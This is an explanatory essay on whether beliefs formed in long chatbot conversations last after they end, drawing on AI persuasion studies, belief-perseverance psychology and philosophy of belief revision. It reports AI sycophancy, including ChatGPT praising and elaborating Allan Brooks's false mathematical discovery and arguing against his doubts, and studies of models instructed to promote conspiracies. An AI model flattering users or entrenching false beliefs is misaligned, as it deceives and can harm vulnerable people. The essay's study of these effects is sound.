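# Do beliefs formed in long conversations with AI persist after the conversations end?

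## What does it mean for a belief to outlast its source?

People change their minds while talking to AI chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which use large language models to hold conversations. Most experiments measure that change within minutes, so they don't show whether it lasts. Researchers studied this question before chatbots existed. Psychologists use the term belief perseverance for keeping a belief after learning that the evidence behind it was worthless, and researchers in politics and advertising have long followed up with audiences to see how much of a message's effect remained.

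The people concerned vary widely. At one end is an ordinary participant in a persuasion experiment. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) asked UK adults how far they agreed with a political statement, had them discuss it with a language model instructed to argue one side, and asked again. The conversations took nine minutes on average. A model instructed only to be as persuasive as possible shifted agreement by about 8 points on a 100-point scale, compared with a control group that had no persuasive conversation. One participant's support for a policy might, for example, have gone from 50 to 58.

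In *Man vs. Machine*, Milton (2026) tells the story of Allan Brooks, a recruiter from Cobourg, Ontario. In May 2025 Brooks asked ChatGPT a question about pi. Within days he believed he had founded a new kind of mathematics, "chronoarithmics", and soon afterwards that it could break the encryption banks and governments rely on. He wrote to the US National Security Agency and the Canadian police, and checked for surveillance vans before leaving the house. The OECD's *ChatGPT Reinforces Delusions, Leading to Mental Health Crisis in Canadian Man* (2025) reports that the exchange took 300 hours over 21 days and that Brooks had no prior mental illness. His conviction is an example of an AI-associated delusion, a delusional belief whose content or strength develops alongside sustained chatbot use, whether or not the chatbot caused it.

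Persistence means something different for the survey participant and for Brooks. For the participant, who may never have noticed the change, it means how many of the 8 points remain some months later, compared with what that person would have thought anyway. For Brooks, points on a scale would miss most of what matters, which is whether he still believed in the discovery, whether he acted on it and what it took to stop him. No one can observe what Brooks would have believed without ChatGPT, so a case history has to take the place of a control group. His belief broke on 24 May, before the conversations had ended, rather than fading afterwards.

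### Belief, attitude, confidence and memory

A belief is a claim about the world that a person accepts as true, for instance that a certain code can be broken. An attitude is a leaning for or against something, such as a tax or a political party. Confidence is how sure a person is of either.

Experiments do not always separate belief, confidence and attitude. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked participants to rate from 0 to 100 how confident they were that a conspiracy theory was true, which combines belief and confidence in one number. The policy experiments measured agreement, which is closer to attitude. Confidence can also change separately from a person's position. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) had 1,500 people state which way they leaned on a series of economic choices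 before some of them consulted a chatbot. On average, the advice moved people away from their initial leaning but made them more confident that they had decided well. A follow-up that records only a person's position will miss such changes in confidence.

A person's memory of a conversation is separate from the beliefs they formed in it. They may still hold an opinion after forgetting the conversation that led to it, or remember every argument without accepting any of them.

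Evidence that a belief has lasted is weak evidence about how the person will act on it. In one experiment, Costello and colleagues asked people to draft a social media post about the theory they had discussed. Three of the four models tested raised private belief in the theory by 16 to 23 points on average, but none of them produced a statistically clear rise in the share of people willing to post in its favour.

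### Three ways to remove a source

A person can lose a source of belief in three ways:

- Withdrawal: the source stops speaking to the person, who learns nothing about its reliability.
- Disclosure: the person learns that the source was biased, mistaken or deceptive, but nobody answers its claims one by one.
- Rebuttal: someone answers the source's particular claims, one by one, with reasons.

Withdrawal, disclosure and rebuttal act on different things, so results for one do not carry over to another. Withdrawal leaves the person's reasons intact, so any decline in the belief has to come from forgetting, new information or contact with people who disagree. Disclosure lowers trust in the speaker, but the argument can still seem sound. Rebuttal addresses only the arguments it covers, and the belief may have gained other support since it formed. A belief that would last through a year of silence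 might therefore collapse after ten minutes of counter-argument. Another might survive the news that its source lied, then fade within a month because nobody mentions the subject again.

Two recent studies test different senses of outlasting a source, which are easy to confuse. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, followed up with participants five to ten months after their policy conversations and found that a small part of the AI's effect remained. Most participants had held several conversations, generally on different issues. This study tested whether beliefs persist after the source is withdrawn. Costello and colleagues told participants that the chatbot had misled them and, in the same session, used a second chatbot conversation to rebut its false claims. Belief had risen by 13.6 points and then fell by 19.2, to below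 where it began. Because participants received both the disclosure and the rebuttal, the result cannot show how much either would have done alone. The study also tested beliefs only minutes after they had formed.

Brooks's case was also a mixture. He took his doubts to Gemini, Google's chatbot, which rated the chance of such a discovery as close to zero and suggested that ChatGPT was mirroring his excitement. This was disclosure, but he then spent half an hour carrying messages between the two chatbots, with Gemini answering ChatGPT's defences, until ChatGPT conceded that the work was false. A week earlier, Brooks had asked Gemini a more leading question, and it had replied that the theory, if viable, would make him a genius, so Gemini's later scepticism may have depended partly on how he worded the question.

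### Measuring what is left

For groups of people, the natural measure is the retention share, the effect still measurable at follow-up divided by the effect measured straight after exposure, each against a control group:

Retention share = (T₂ − C₂) ÷ (T₁ − C₁)

T and C are the average scores of the treated and control groups. The subscript 1 marks the measurement right after the conversation, and 2 marks the follow-up. In a hypothetical trial, 1,000 people discuss a policy with a persuasive chatbot and another 1,000 discuss gardening with it.

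| Average agreement (0–100) | Before | Straight after | Three months later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treated group | 50 | 62 | 57 |
| Control group | 50 | 52 | 55 |
| Difference | 0 | 10 | 2 |

The retention share is 2 ÷ 10, or 20%. Without the control group, an analyst would see the score rise 12 points and later settle 7 points above the start, and would report that 58% of the effect had persisted. But most of those 7 points reflect a rise in opinion that occurred in both groups, perhaps because the policy was in the news. If the news had pushed opinion down, leaving out the control group would have hidden an effect that was still present.

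A study can sometimes do without this comparison over short periods. Costello and colleagues left out a no-conversation group because earlier work had found almost no change in people who chatted about something unrelated. It is reasonable to assume that beliefs would otherwise stay about the same during a single session, but not over ten months.

The share is erratic when the first effect is tiny, because it is calculated by dividing by that effect. It can also fall below zero. For the corrected conspiracy beliefs, the same calculation gives about −40%, because participants ended up more sceptical than they had been at the start.

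Dropout is harder to deal with. Suppose that everyone in the treated group was at 62 straight after the conversation, and that three months later half are at 60 and half at 54, for the average of 57 in the table. If everyone in the first half answers the follow-up survey but only every second person in the other half does, the average among those who answer is 58. The effect then appears to be 3 points and the retention share 30%. If the missing answers are in the first half instead, the share appears to be 10%. The early data would not reveal the problem. Equal return rates would not rule it out either, since the control group might lose a quarter of its members at random while the treated group lost a quarter selectively.

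In the 2026 study by Hackenburg and colleagues, about 69% of participants in the attitude experiments answered the later survey. The researchers recalculated the immediate effect using only the conversations they re-surveyed, so the share of the effect that lasted was based on the same people at both times. Return rates were similar after AI and human conversations, and the AI's lead over human persuaders held when the researchers reweighted the sample and calculated limits for the effect of uneven dropout. These last checks apply to the comparison between AI and humans, but the share that lasted depends on the comparison with the control group, which needs separate checks.

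### What an average can hide

A retention share of 20% is a group average, so it is the same whether everyone keeps a fifth of the change or a fifth of people keep all of it. Suppose the conversation moved each of the 1,000 treated people by 10 points. If everyone keeps 2 points, the average effect at follow-up is 2 points. If 200 people keep all 10 points and 800 keep none, the average is again 2, because 200 × 10 ÷ 1,000 = 2.

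The difference matters for designing interruption safeguards, which are features or rules that pause, limit or end a person's interaction with an AI. If the remaining effect is slight in everyone, waiting may be enough. If it instead persists undiminished in 200 people, waiting has not helped them, and a limit on all users would mostly inconvenience those who were going to recover anyway. It would be more useful to find those 200 people and address what they had been told.

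Rare, drastic changes in belief barely change an average. If one person in 1,000 goes from complete disbelief to complete certainty and stays there, the group's mean rises by a tenth of a point on a 100-point scale. The cases at issue are roughly that rare. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude and found a severe potential for distorting the user's picture of reality in fewer than one in a thousand. They rated what a conversation could lead to because they could not observe what users went on to believe.

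Telling the two cases apart is difficult because nobody can observe the same person both with and without the conversation. *Predicting the Distribution of Treatment Effects* (2024) calls this limit the fundamental problem of causal inference. The spread of scores offers some help. *Beyond Conditional Averages* (2022) explains that if people react differently, the treated group's scores may be distributed differently from the control group's. In the invented trial, if control scores have a standard deviation of 25 and the 200 who keep everything are a random fifth of the group, the treated group's standard deviation would be 25.3, a difference too small for most studies to detect.

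In the first experiment by Costello and colleagues, the chatbot shifted belief by a similar amount on average whether it argued for a conspiracy theory (13.6 points) or against one (12.1 points). But shifts of 40 points or more were more common among people who heard the case against (16%) than among those who heard the case in favour (7%).

### How a chatbot differs from a pamphlet

A chatbot can answer a reader's objections, unlike a pamphlet, which is the same for everyone. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues found that conversations were more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model, by 41% with one model and 52% with another, measured immediately afterwards. Part of that advantage may come from the number of claims a chatbot makes. When the 2026 study limited its AI persuaders to human message length and typing speed, they made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead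 of 37, and their effect fell by 4.2 points. A chatbot can also respond to a doubt as soon as the user raises it. When Brooks asked whether ChatGPT was stuck in a role-playing loop, it wrote several paragraphs arguing that it was not.

Chatbots also tend toward sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering the user regardless of the truth. Sharma and colleagues trace it partly to training on human ratings, which can reward agreement over accuracy. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. The problem has persisted through several generations of models. Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026), in *FIGS*, tested eight widely used models in conversations where a simulated user kept pressing. The models either gave in or, when instructed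 to put accuracy first, gave cold, dismissive replies.

Agreement matters for persistence because it makes it harder to tell where a belief came from. Unlike a pamphlet's claims, which come from its author, chronoarithmics grew out of Brooks's own remarks, which ChatGPT praised and elaborated, so the user's contribution remains when the chatbot is gone. Still, sycophancy does not always entrench a view. The chatbot that Conlon and Schwardmann tested gave 63% more arguments for a user's leaning than against it, but people who had leaned in opposite directions ended up closer together. Of the 249 researchers they surveyed, 82% had predicted the reverse. Those consultations were brief and about set problems, unlike Brooks's three weeks on a personal discovery.

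The chatbot also has a memory, which is stored information about the user that shapes later replies. OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes how ChatGPT's memory developed. In 2024 it was a list of saved notes. In April 2025, shortly before Brooks's first question about pi, OpenAI added a background process that draws on many past chats, and in 2026 it replaced this with a more capable one. Memory can increase sycophancy. Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, tested models with two weeks of real context from 38 users and found that memory profiles increased agreement the most, by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

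An AI system's memory can also keep the contents of a conversation after it ends. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, deleting a chat may not delete a memory saved separately from it, and if a user turns memory off and later back on, ChatGPT may form new memories from old chats. Users can correct or delete these memories, but they have no reason to if they still hold the beliefs recorded there.

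A user can reopen a chatbot at any time and, unlike someone rereading a pamphlet, get new replies fitted to whatever has happened since. Trials of AI persuasion typically give people one conversation, or a few, and then no further contact. Outside trials, contact stops only for as long as the user stays away. Hackenburg and colleagues leave it to future work to test whether repeated conversations sustain or compound the persuasive effect.

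## Do people keep beliefs whose evidence has been shown to be false?

Psychologists began to test this in the 1970s by deceiving volunteers and then admitting the deception. In *Perseverance in self-perception and social perception*, Ross, Lepper and Hubbard (1975) asked 60 female high-school students and 144 female undergraduates to tell real suicide notes from fake ones, and told them that the task tested social sensitivity and empathy. The researchers then gave each participant a false score, assigned at random, showing that she had done well or badly.

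The researchers then told participants that their scores were false, a procedure called outcome debriefing. The participants understood and accepted this, but those given high false scores still rated their own ability higher, and expected to do better on future tests, than those given low ones.

Pride might explain this, since people who have just heard that they are perceptive may be slow to give the idea up. The second experiment offers a check. Observers watched each participant receive her score and then overheard the debriefing. As Ross and colleagues report, the observers' impressions of the participant's ability also survived, although the observers had no success or failure of their own to defend. (Process debriefing, which adds an explanation of how false impressions survive, generally did remove the participants' mistaken views of themselves.)

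### Risk-taking firefighters

In *Perseverance of Social Theories* (1980), Anderson, Lepper and Ross studied a theory about the world rather than beliefs about a person. They gave Stanford undergraduates short descriptions of two firefighters, one successful and one a failure, with each one's answers to a test of risk preference. The successful firefighter preferred risky choices in the version half the students saw, and cautious ones in the version the other half saw. Every student in the first experiment wrote a page explaining the link between risk preference and success. Two-thirds of them then learned that the researchers had invented the link, had shown other students the opposite, and did not know which was true.

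The students mostly kept believing in whichever link they had seen. One measure asked how often good and bad firefighters would choose the risky option on five new test questions. Without a debriefing, the two groups' answers differed by 53 percentage points. Among debriefed students, the difference was still 37 points, about 70% as large, and the drop in belief across all the measures was small enough to be due to chance. The students had based their beliefs on only two case histories, which would have been poor evidence even if they had been real.

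A second experiment, with 60 students, tested whether writing the explanation mattered. The table shows the difference between students who saw risk succeed and students who saw caution succeed, calculated from the published averages. A completely effective debriefing would have brought every figure in the last two columns close to zero.

| Distance between the two groups | No debriefing | Debriefed, no explanation written | Debriefed after writing an explanation |
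|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated risky choices, whole test (percentage points) | 111 | 54 (48%) | 74 (67%) |
| Estimated risky choices, five new questions (percentage points) | 81 | 36 (45%) | 68 (84%) |
| Predictions about four new trainees (maximum 8) | 5.2 | 0.8 (15%) | 3.8 (73%) |

Students who did not write an explanation kept part of the belief, though on the last measure the remainder was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Among those who wrote one, between two-thirds and five-sixths of the distance remained. Those shares may be somewhat too high, because the students in the first column had not written explanations, and writing one might have strengthened the belief before any debriefing. Each average also comes from only ten people, so the ordering of the columns is more reliable than the percentages.

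### How an explanation comes to hold up a belief

Anderson and colleagues think the explanation becomes a reason in its own right. For one of their students, the process would run like this:

1. She reads about a successful firefighter who takes risks.
2. She looks for a cause, and it occurs to her that saving people from a burning building takes nerve.
3. This idea draws on what she already knows about fires, so it would be plausible even if she had never read the case histories.
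4. She learns that the case histories are fictitious and discards them. Her idea about burning buildings is as plausible as before, and it still implies that risk-takers make better firefighters.

The process also depends on her not considering the opposite explanation. Students in the other group found it just as easy to explain why caution helps, by picturing a reckless trainee who rushes into danger and puts everyone at risk. The debriefing gives her no particular reason to think of this explanation, so she doesn't weigh her own against it.

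Consistent with this account, belief in the first experiment survived better among students who gave a general reason why risk or caution should matter than among those who merely restated what the two firefighters had chosen. The second experiment found a difference in the same direction, but it was too weak to be conclusive. Anderson, New and Speer (1985) extended this idea in *Argument Availability as a Mediator of Social Theory Perseverance*, proposing that a person's belief depends on how readily arguments for each side come to mind.

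If that is right, supplying the missing arguments should weaken the belief. Siebert and Siebert (2023), in *Effective mitigation of the belief perseverance bias after the retraction of misinformation*, repeated the firefighter experiment with a longer false article favouring risk-takers. They measured opinion on a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 means no link between risk-taking and success. Participants whose opinions stayed biased after the retraction then received one of several treatments. Among those given three ready-made arguments for the opposite view, the average fell from 5.40 to 3.87, slightly below its level before the article. It fell from 5.33 to 4.78 among those who had to write such arguments themselves, and hardly changed among those who filled in an unrelated questionnaire.

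The result supports the mechanism but does not prove it. Three good arguments for caution would probably shift anyone's opinion towards caution, whether or not that opinion depended on an earlier explanation. The average may have returned to its starting point because the effect of these arguments happened to cancel the effect of the earlier persuasion.

The mechanism is not obviously a fault, either. Anderson and colleagues accept that bad evidence can draw people's attention to a real cause, or to good evidence they had overlooked, and that they may then be right to keep the belief. Their narrower complaint is that the same student could as easily have ended up defending the opposite theory, because they chose at random which story each student read. The philosopher Gilbert Harman later used these experiments in an argument about whether people must keep track of their reasons.

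### The warehouse fire

A second line of research concerns the continued influence effect, in which people remember that information was retracted but still use it in later reasoning. The best-known demonstration is in Johnson and Seifert's 1994 paper, and two conference papers by the same researchers report experiments of the same design.

Johnson and Seifert (1992), in *Memory and Discredited Information*, gave 64 students a booklet of 13 short messages about a warehouse fire. The students could not turn back to earlier messages. In the fifth message, they read that a storage closet contained cans of oil paint and gas cylinders. In a later message, a police investigator corrected this, saying that the closet had been empty. Students in a control group read from the start that it was empty. After a recall test and ten minutes on an unrelated task, everyone answered questions about the fire,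 such as what could have caused the explosions.

Students who had read the correction still attributed the fire to carelessly stored paint and gas more often than the control group did. It made no difference whether the correction came on the next page or near the end of the booklet. Students who read it on the next page had little time to draw conclusions from the false fact, so they must have used it after learning that it was false. This counts against the obvious explanation, that people draw conclusions from a false fact before it is corrected and later fail to find and undo them all.

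*Correcting Causal Explanations in Memory* (Johnson and Seifert, 1993) then examined why people keep using a retracted fact. Students who read about the paint and cylinders and saw no correction gave an average of 3.9 answers based on them. Students who saw a correction gave 3.4, which was not reliably fewer. A third group read that the same materials were in a shop across the street, where they were unlikely to have fed the fire, and gave only 1.1. Most of this group could name the shop's stock when asked, so memory alone could not explain why students who saw the correction still based answers on the paint and cylinders.

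In the next experiment, some students learned only that the closet had been empty. They gave 4.1 answers based on paint and gas on average, about as many as students who saw no correction (4.3). Others also read that investigators had found petrol-soaked rags in suspicious circumstances, which suggested arson, and they gave 2.6. Students who read about the arson but never about the paint still gave 2.1, because the scoring also counted general remarks about carelessness. Giving students another cause for the fire therefore removed most of the effect of the paint and gas story.

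These results favour the view that a bare retraction leaves a gap in the reader's mental model, her understanding of what caused what. Without the paint, nothing in the story explains the explosions or the toxic smoke, so she keeps using it as the explanation. The rival view attributes the error to a failure of retrieval. A question about smoke brings the paint to mind automatically, while recalling the correction takes effort and sometimes happens too late.

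About 95% of the students who received the bare denial recalled it when asked about corrections. This does not rule out failed retrieval, because recalling the denial unprompted, while thinking about smoke, is harder. In the 1993 results, even students who had the arson explanation mentioned the paint or gas without qualification about three times each, nearly as often as everyone else who had read about them, which also fits the retrieval view. Ecker, Lewandowsky and Tang (2010), in *Explicit warnings reduce but do not eliminate the continued influence of misinformation*, found that telling people about the effect in advance reduced their reliance on the retracted information but did not end it. Both accounts may be correct, since a gap in the story can explain why people return to the old cause, and failed retrieval can explain why they don't reject it.

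A simpler possibility is that readers take the denied statement as a hint, because in ordinary conversation people don't mention paint cans for no reason. If so, part of the effect may come from a sensible guess about what the writer meant. Bush, Johnson and Seifert raise this possibility in the subtitle of *The Implications of Corrections*, which is a question about why anyone mentioned the corrected statement.

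Counting answers that fit a retracted fact doesn't directly measure what people believe. In Johnson and Seifert's first 1993 experiment, most students relied on the paint and gas in some of their answers, but only 13% named those materials when asked directly what was responsible for the fire.

### How large the effect is

The continued influence effect is small on average across many experiments. *A Meta-Analytic Examination of the Continued Influence of Misinformation* (Walter and Tukachinsky, 2020) combined 32 studies with 6,527 participants. The misinformation's remaining influence after a correction was a correlation of 0.05, equivalent to about a tenth of a standard deviation, and was barely statistically significant.

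Individual perseverance experiments give much larger figures. In the 2023 firefighter study, average opinion among all 366 participants rose from 4.26 to 5.55 after the false article and fell only to 5.10 after the retraction. About 65% of the shift, or 0.8 standard deviations, remained. In *Enhancing misinformation correction*, Siebert and Siebert (2024) used a false article about the productivity of remote work with 876 participants. Average opinion rose less, from 4.08 to 4.82, but was still 4.62 after the retraction, so about 73% of the shift remained.

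Part of the discrepancy probably comes from differences in the corrections. In the firefighter and remote-work retractions, people were told only that the article was invented. Corrections in the wider literature often give reasons, and Walter and Tukachinsky found that coherent corrections work better. Walter and Murphy, in *How to Unring the Bell*, likewise found that appeals to coherence did better than plain fact-checking. The comparison also differs, since Siebert and Siebert compared people with their own earlier answers and had no control group that never saw the article.

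Meta-analysts also disagree about what to average. A correction's effect can be measured by how far it lowers belief compared with seeing the misinformation alone, or by how much belief remains compared with never having seen the misinformation. Chan and Albarracin's 2023 analysis of false claims about science combined the two measures into one score, on which zero means that corrections remove as much belief as they leave. The score was 0.19 standard deviations, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero, and some readers concluded that corrections do not work.

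Butler and colleagues objected that the merged score had misled people. *Reply to: Corrections are effective for science misinformation* (Chan and Albarracin, 2025) defends the merging but separately reports how much corrections lowered belief, which was 0.39 standard deviations. That is a real effect, although an earlier meta-analysis covering a wider range of topics had found more than 1.1. The separate figures are more useful for studying whether beliefs persist, because a correction can greatly weaken a false belief and still leave a measurable part of it.

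According to the same reply, results in this field are skewed in a way that suggests selective publication, and the direction of the skew depends on what the researchers were studying. Those who study corrections may leave failed corrections unpublished, while those who study persistence may leave out cases where people gave up the belief. If so, published experiments on belief perseverance make beliefs look more durable than they are.

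### Replications and objections

Both effects have reappeared in recent studies, with qualifications. Siebert and Siebert classed 68.5% of their participants as persevering in a 2023 study, but only 42% in a 2024 study about remote work. They suggest the second figure was lower because people are harder to sway on subjects they already have opinions about. Consistent with this, most of the difference came from how many people the article swayed initially (85% in 2023 and 58% in 2024). Among those it swayed, 80% stayed biased after the retraction in the first study and 72% in the second.

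These percentages are approximate. In the 2023 study, participants counted as persevering if their scores ended at least 0.2 points above where they started on the seven-point scale. The researchers used different questions at each stage, so some people would have passed this cutoff by chance, but the averages do not depend on it.

Laurent, Kosinski and Rusinek (2023), in *I know It's false, but I keep thinking*, repeated the warehouse experiment with 44 French speakers. Participants divided points among four possible answers to each of six questions. Those who had read the false report and its correction gave 21.7 out of 60 points to answers about the closet's contents, while the control group gave 15.8, close to an even split. The difference was 0.69 standard deviations, less than half of the 1.52 in the original experiment. With so few participants, the true figure could be anywhere from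 almost nothing to 1.3.

An earlier computerised version by Connor Desai and Reimers found no difference between the groups. But its control group had read a correction that mentioned the paint and cylinders, so both groups had encountered the idea. Laurent and colleagues also point out that its participants had to spend at least ten seconds on each message, which may have made them read the correction more carefully.

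A more basic objection is that participants have little reason to trust a debriefing, since the experimenter has just admitted to lying and might be lying again. Someone who thinks there is a one-in-three chance that the firefighters were real should keep some of her belief.

Anderson and colleagues reply that participants could describe the debriefing accurately in interviews afterwards and that none voiced suspicion. They thought the link they had seen was the true one. One even warned the researchers that in the other half of the experiment, "it will be impossible to convince anybody that the true relationship is negative." But few students would tell a researcher that they suspected another lie. The comparison between students who had and had not written explanations is better evidence. Both groups received the same debriefing from the same people, so distrust of the experimenter should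 have affected them equally, yet belief survived more strongly among those who had explained it. In the warehouse studies, moreover, the correction comes from a police investigator in the story, not from an experimenter who has admitted deceiving participants.

Participants might also repeat an earlier answer to look consistent. Anderson and colleagues point to a previous experiment with the same materials in which beliefs persisted even though participants were not asked for any opinion before the debriefing. The questions also changed in the two later studies, which makes it difficult to simply repeat an answer.

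People do give up some beliefs when the evidence for them is shown to be false. *Does Exonerating an Accused Researcher Restore the Researcher's Credibility?* reports two studies in which participants read an accusation against a scientist and then learned that the scientist had been exonerated. Their opinion of the scientist recovered to about the level of a control group that had read no accusation. An accusation may be unusually easy to undo, because everyone knows what a false accusation is, and "cleared of the charge" is a more complete story than "the closet was empty."

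The effect may also be brief. In *The impact of group discussion on the theory-perseverance bias*, students learned that their information was fictitious, then gave their opinions either at once or after seven minutes of thinking about the subject, discussing it in a group, or reading a transcript of a group discussion. Only those who answered at once were biased. The passage of time alone probably doesn't explain the difference, since the questionnaire group in the 2023 firefighter study was as biased after its unrelated task as before. Thinking about the subject gives people a chance to come up with the opposite explanation, which the debriefing had not prompted them to do.

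Siebert and Siebert acknowledge that their studies, like most in the field, captured only short-term effects. *The Temporal Effects of Story and Statistical Evidence on Belief Change* describes an experiment that tested readers immediately, after 48 hours or after a week. Vividly presented statistics still had an effect after a week, whereas stories were less persuasive. This contrasts with the stories of the two firefighters, which sustained a theory so well. However, nobody told these readers that their evidence was false, so the experiment tests only whether beliefs last once people stop seeing the evidence.

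### The backfire effect

A correction backfires when people believe the false claim more strongly after reading it than before. Early experiments on political misinformation popularized this idea. It is a much stronger claim than belief perseverance, which requires only that a correction doesn't fully undo the false belief. If corrections did backfire, arguing with a mistaken person would be worse than saying nothing.

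Researchers have looked across many political topics for a backfire effect, in which a correction strengthens the false belief, and have rarely found one. *Fact-Checking* (2020), a meta-analysis of corrections to political claims, found that they moved beliefs in the right direction by 0.29 standard deviations on average. Existing beliefs and ideology weakened that effect considerably but did not reverse it. In both experiments by Siebert and Siebert, the retraction moved average opinion part of the way back to its starting point. Chan and Albarracin's merged score, on which a negative number would mean backfire, was slightly positive.

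Correction might still strengthen the belief in a few people while weakening it in most, but isolated reports of backfire seldom show a larger change than chance and repeated measurement would produce. On present evidence, correcting someone is unlikely to strengthen the belief, and the more realistic concern is that the correction won't weaken it enough.

### What carries over to conversations with a chatbot

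Like the firefighter students, a person who develops a theory with a chatbot explains why it would be true, but does so many times. Allan Brooks spent three weeks exchanging explanations with a chatbot of why his new mathematics worked. Each explanation could seem plausible on its own and support the next. If writing one page can help a belief about firefighters survive a debriefing, 300 hours of explanation might make a belief much more persistent, although no experiment has tested anything close to that.

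Several conditions that weaken corrections are also common in long conversations. Walter and Tukachinsky found corrections less effective when the misinformation came from a credible source, when people had seen it many times, and when the correction was delayed. All three conditions apply to a user who trusts the chatbot and returns to the same theory every day. But corrections worked better when they came from the source of the misinformation, and Brooks stopped believing in his work when ChatGPT conceded that it was false.

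The experiments lack much of what makes Brooks's case serious. Their participants spent minutes on a subject they had not chosen and lost nothing by changing their minds, whereas Brooks had alerted the authorities to his discovery. High stakes could make a belief harder to give up, because giving it up means admitting a serious mistake. They could also lead a person to check the belief, as Brooks did when he took his doubts to Gemini. The students in the firefighter experiment had no reason to check theirs.

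Laboratory evidence is also unusually easy to discredit, because the researchers invented all of it and can say so in a sentence. A long conversation with a chatbot mixes true statements, errors, flattery and the user's own ideas, so a user who learns that chatbots flatter people still does not know which parts to discard. Some of the mathematics Brooks discussed, for example, was presumably sound. A chatbot user can also ask for a new explanation once the original evidence has been discredited, which the student could not do.

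The warehouse experiments suggest that a user might sincerely say his mathematical discovery was false and still reason from it when the question is about something else. For example, if he had come to think that agencies were watching him because of his work, he might accept that the mathematics was wrong but still feel uneasy about a van parked outside, because he has no other explanation for why it is there.

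## Is it irrational to keep a belief after its source is gone?

Whether a person should keep a belief depends partly on how she lost its source. Suppose a tenant with headaches becomes convinced, while talking to a chatbot, that mould in her flat is causing them. If she then cancels her subscription, she learns nothing new about the mould, so she has no more reason to doubt the theory than before. But suppose she learns instead that the chatbot agrees with whatever its users suspect. It would have agreed with her even if the mould was harmless, so its agreement never supported the theory.

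Schwarz, in *Dynamic Rationality and Disproportionate Belief*, defends keeping a belief even when a person's evidence for it has deteriorated and now reveals less than it did. Dropping the belief would foreseeably make her less accurate. It would also expose her to a Dutch book, a set of bets that each look fair to her but together guarantee a loss. The tenant who can no longer reread her chats is in roughly this position. But Schwarz's defence covers only beliefs that the earlier evidence supported, and a belief that was unreasonable from the start does not become reasonable because the conversation has ended.

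### Harman's argument

Gilbert Harman drew a more general lesson from the debriefing experiments. His book *Change in View* (1986) compares two theories of how people should revise their beliefs.

According to the foundations theory, a person should hold a belief only if she has a satisfactory reason for it. As Doyle (1992) explains in *Reason Maintenance and Belief Revision*, this means she should keep the belief while an independent reason for it remains and abandon it when the last one is gone. According to the coherence theory, she may keep a belief, whatever its origin, as long as it fits with her other beliefs, and when she has to revise her beliefs she should change as little as possible. Harman holds that beliefs fit together especially when one explains another.

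His example is a student called Karen, who receives test results showing an aptitude for music and none for history. Her grades had suggested the opposite, so she decides that her history course must have been easy and that she hadn't worked hard enough at music. Later she learns that the scores belonged to someone else. On the foundations theory, she should give up all these conclusions, but on the coherence theory she may be entitled to keep them, because they still explain one another and her grades.

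Harman argued against the foundations theory on the grounds that people rarely remember why they came to believe something. If they had to abandon every belief whose justification they had lost, they would have to abandon most of what they know, which he considered absurd. He also argued that they should not try to keep better records, because memory is limited and the records would fill it with trivia. He took the debriefing experiments as evidence that people do not keep track of their reasons. He thought participants kept their beliefs because they could not tell that those beliefs depended on the discredited evidence.

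His rule, as Feldman (1989) summarises it, is that a debriefed person should abandon a belief when she positively believes that her reasons for it are no good, not merely when she has no reason in mind. The advice therefore depends on what she remembers. If the tenant recalls that the chatbot's agreement was all she had to go on, she should give up the mould theory once she learns how the chatbot works, but she may keep it if she has forgotten the connection.

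### Replies to Harman

Godden (2012), in *Rethinking the debriefing paradigm*, argues that by Harman's own rule, keeping the belief is irrational even on the coherence theory. Participants learn in a debriefing that their evidence was worthless, which is the kind of positive undermining the rule describes. This argument is convincing for someone whose only reason was the false evidence, but less so for the firefighter students who had written explanations, because the debriefing did not discredit those explanations.

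Feldman disputes the claim that the foundations theory would eliminate most of our knowledge, because people who lose their original justification for a belief often gain another. He could not remember how he had learned that Mario Cuomo was governor of New York, but he knew that his beliefs about prominent politicians were generally right and that nobody had recently corrected him on this one. He also thinks that some beliefs do lose their justification. If he believed that it would be sunny for Sunday's picnic, but had neither a forecast nor general grounds like those in the Cuomo case, the belief would be unjustified, even though he had no reason to think it was badly founded.

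Feldman's substitute justification is better for some beliefs than for others. Someone who was wrong about who the governor is would soon be corrected. The tenant can't treat the lack of correction as evidence, because she has told nobody her theory. Someone who formed a belief in months of private conversation may also never have shared it with anyone who could correct it.

Other critics doubt that the difficulty of keeping records shows much. Millgram (1991), in *Harman's Hardness Arguments*, points out that a computer can easily record which beliefs rest on which and delete those left without support. Measuring how well a whole system of beliefs coheres is probably much harder, perhaps beyond any computer, though Harman never defined coherence exactly enough to be sure. Doyle, who built a record-keeping program of this kind in 1979, argues that people's failure to reason that way doesn't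 make it a bad way to reason. Pollock and Gillies, in *Belief Revision and Epistemology*, likewise hold that a proper account of revision has to consider the arguments behind beliefs as well as the beliefs and their logical relations.

Doyle also shows how to bring the two theories closer together. A foundations theorist could count "nobody has directly challenged this" as a reason for any belief, one that lapses when a challenge comes. The tenant could then keep her belief about mould until someone directly challenged it. The remaining dispute is whether the news that chatbots flatter people directly challenges that belief, which depends on whether she knows where she got it.

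### When the source is forgotten

Philosophers call this the problem of forgotten evidence. Alvin Goldman used it to argue against theories on which a belief's justification depends only on what the person has in mind now. In his example, Sally reads about the health benefits of broccoli in the science pages of the *New York Times*. A year later, she still believes in them but has forgotten the article. Most people would say her belief is still justified. Yet someone who got the same claim from a disreputable source, and has also forgotten the source, might feel just as confident and have the same things in mind.

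According to preservationism, a remembered belief stays as rational or irrational as it was when it was formed. Sally's belief stays rational and the other person's stays irrational, unless either of them learns something new. Egeland (2020) notes in *Against overconfidence* that this has been called a received view, but argues that a person's justification has to be accessible to her.

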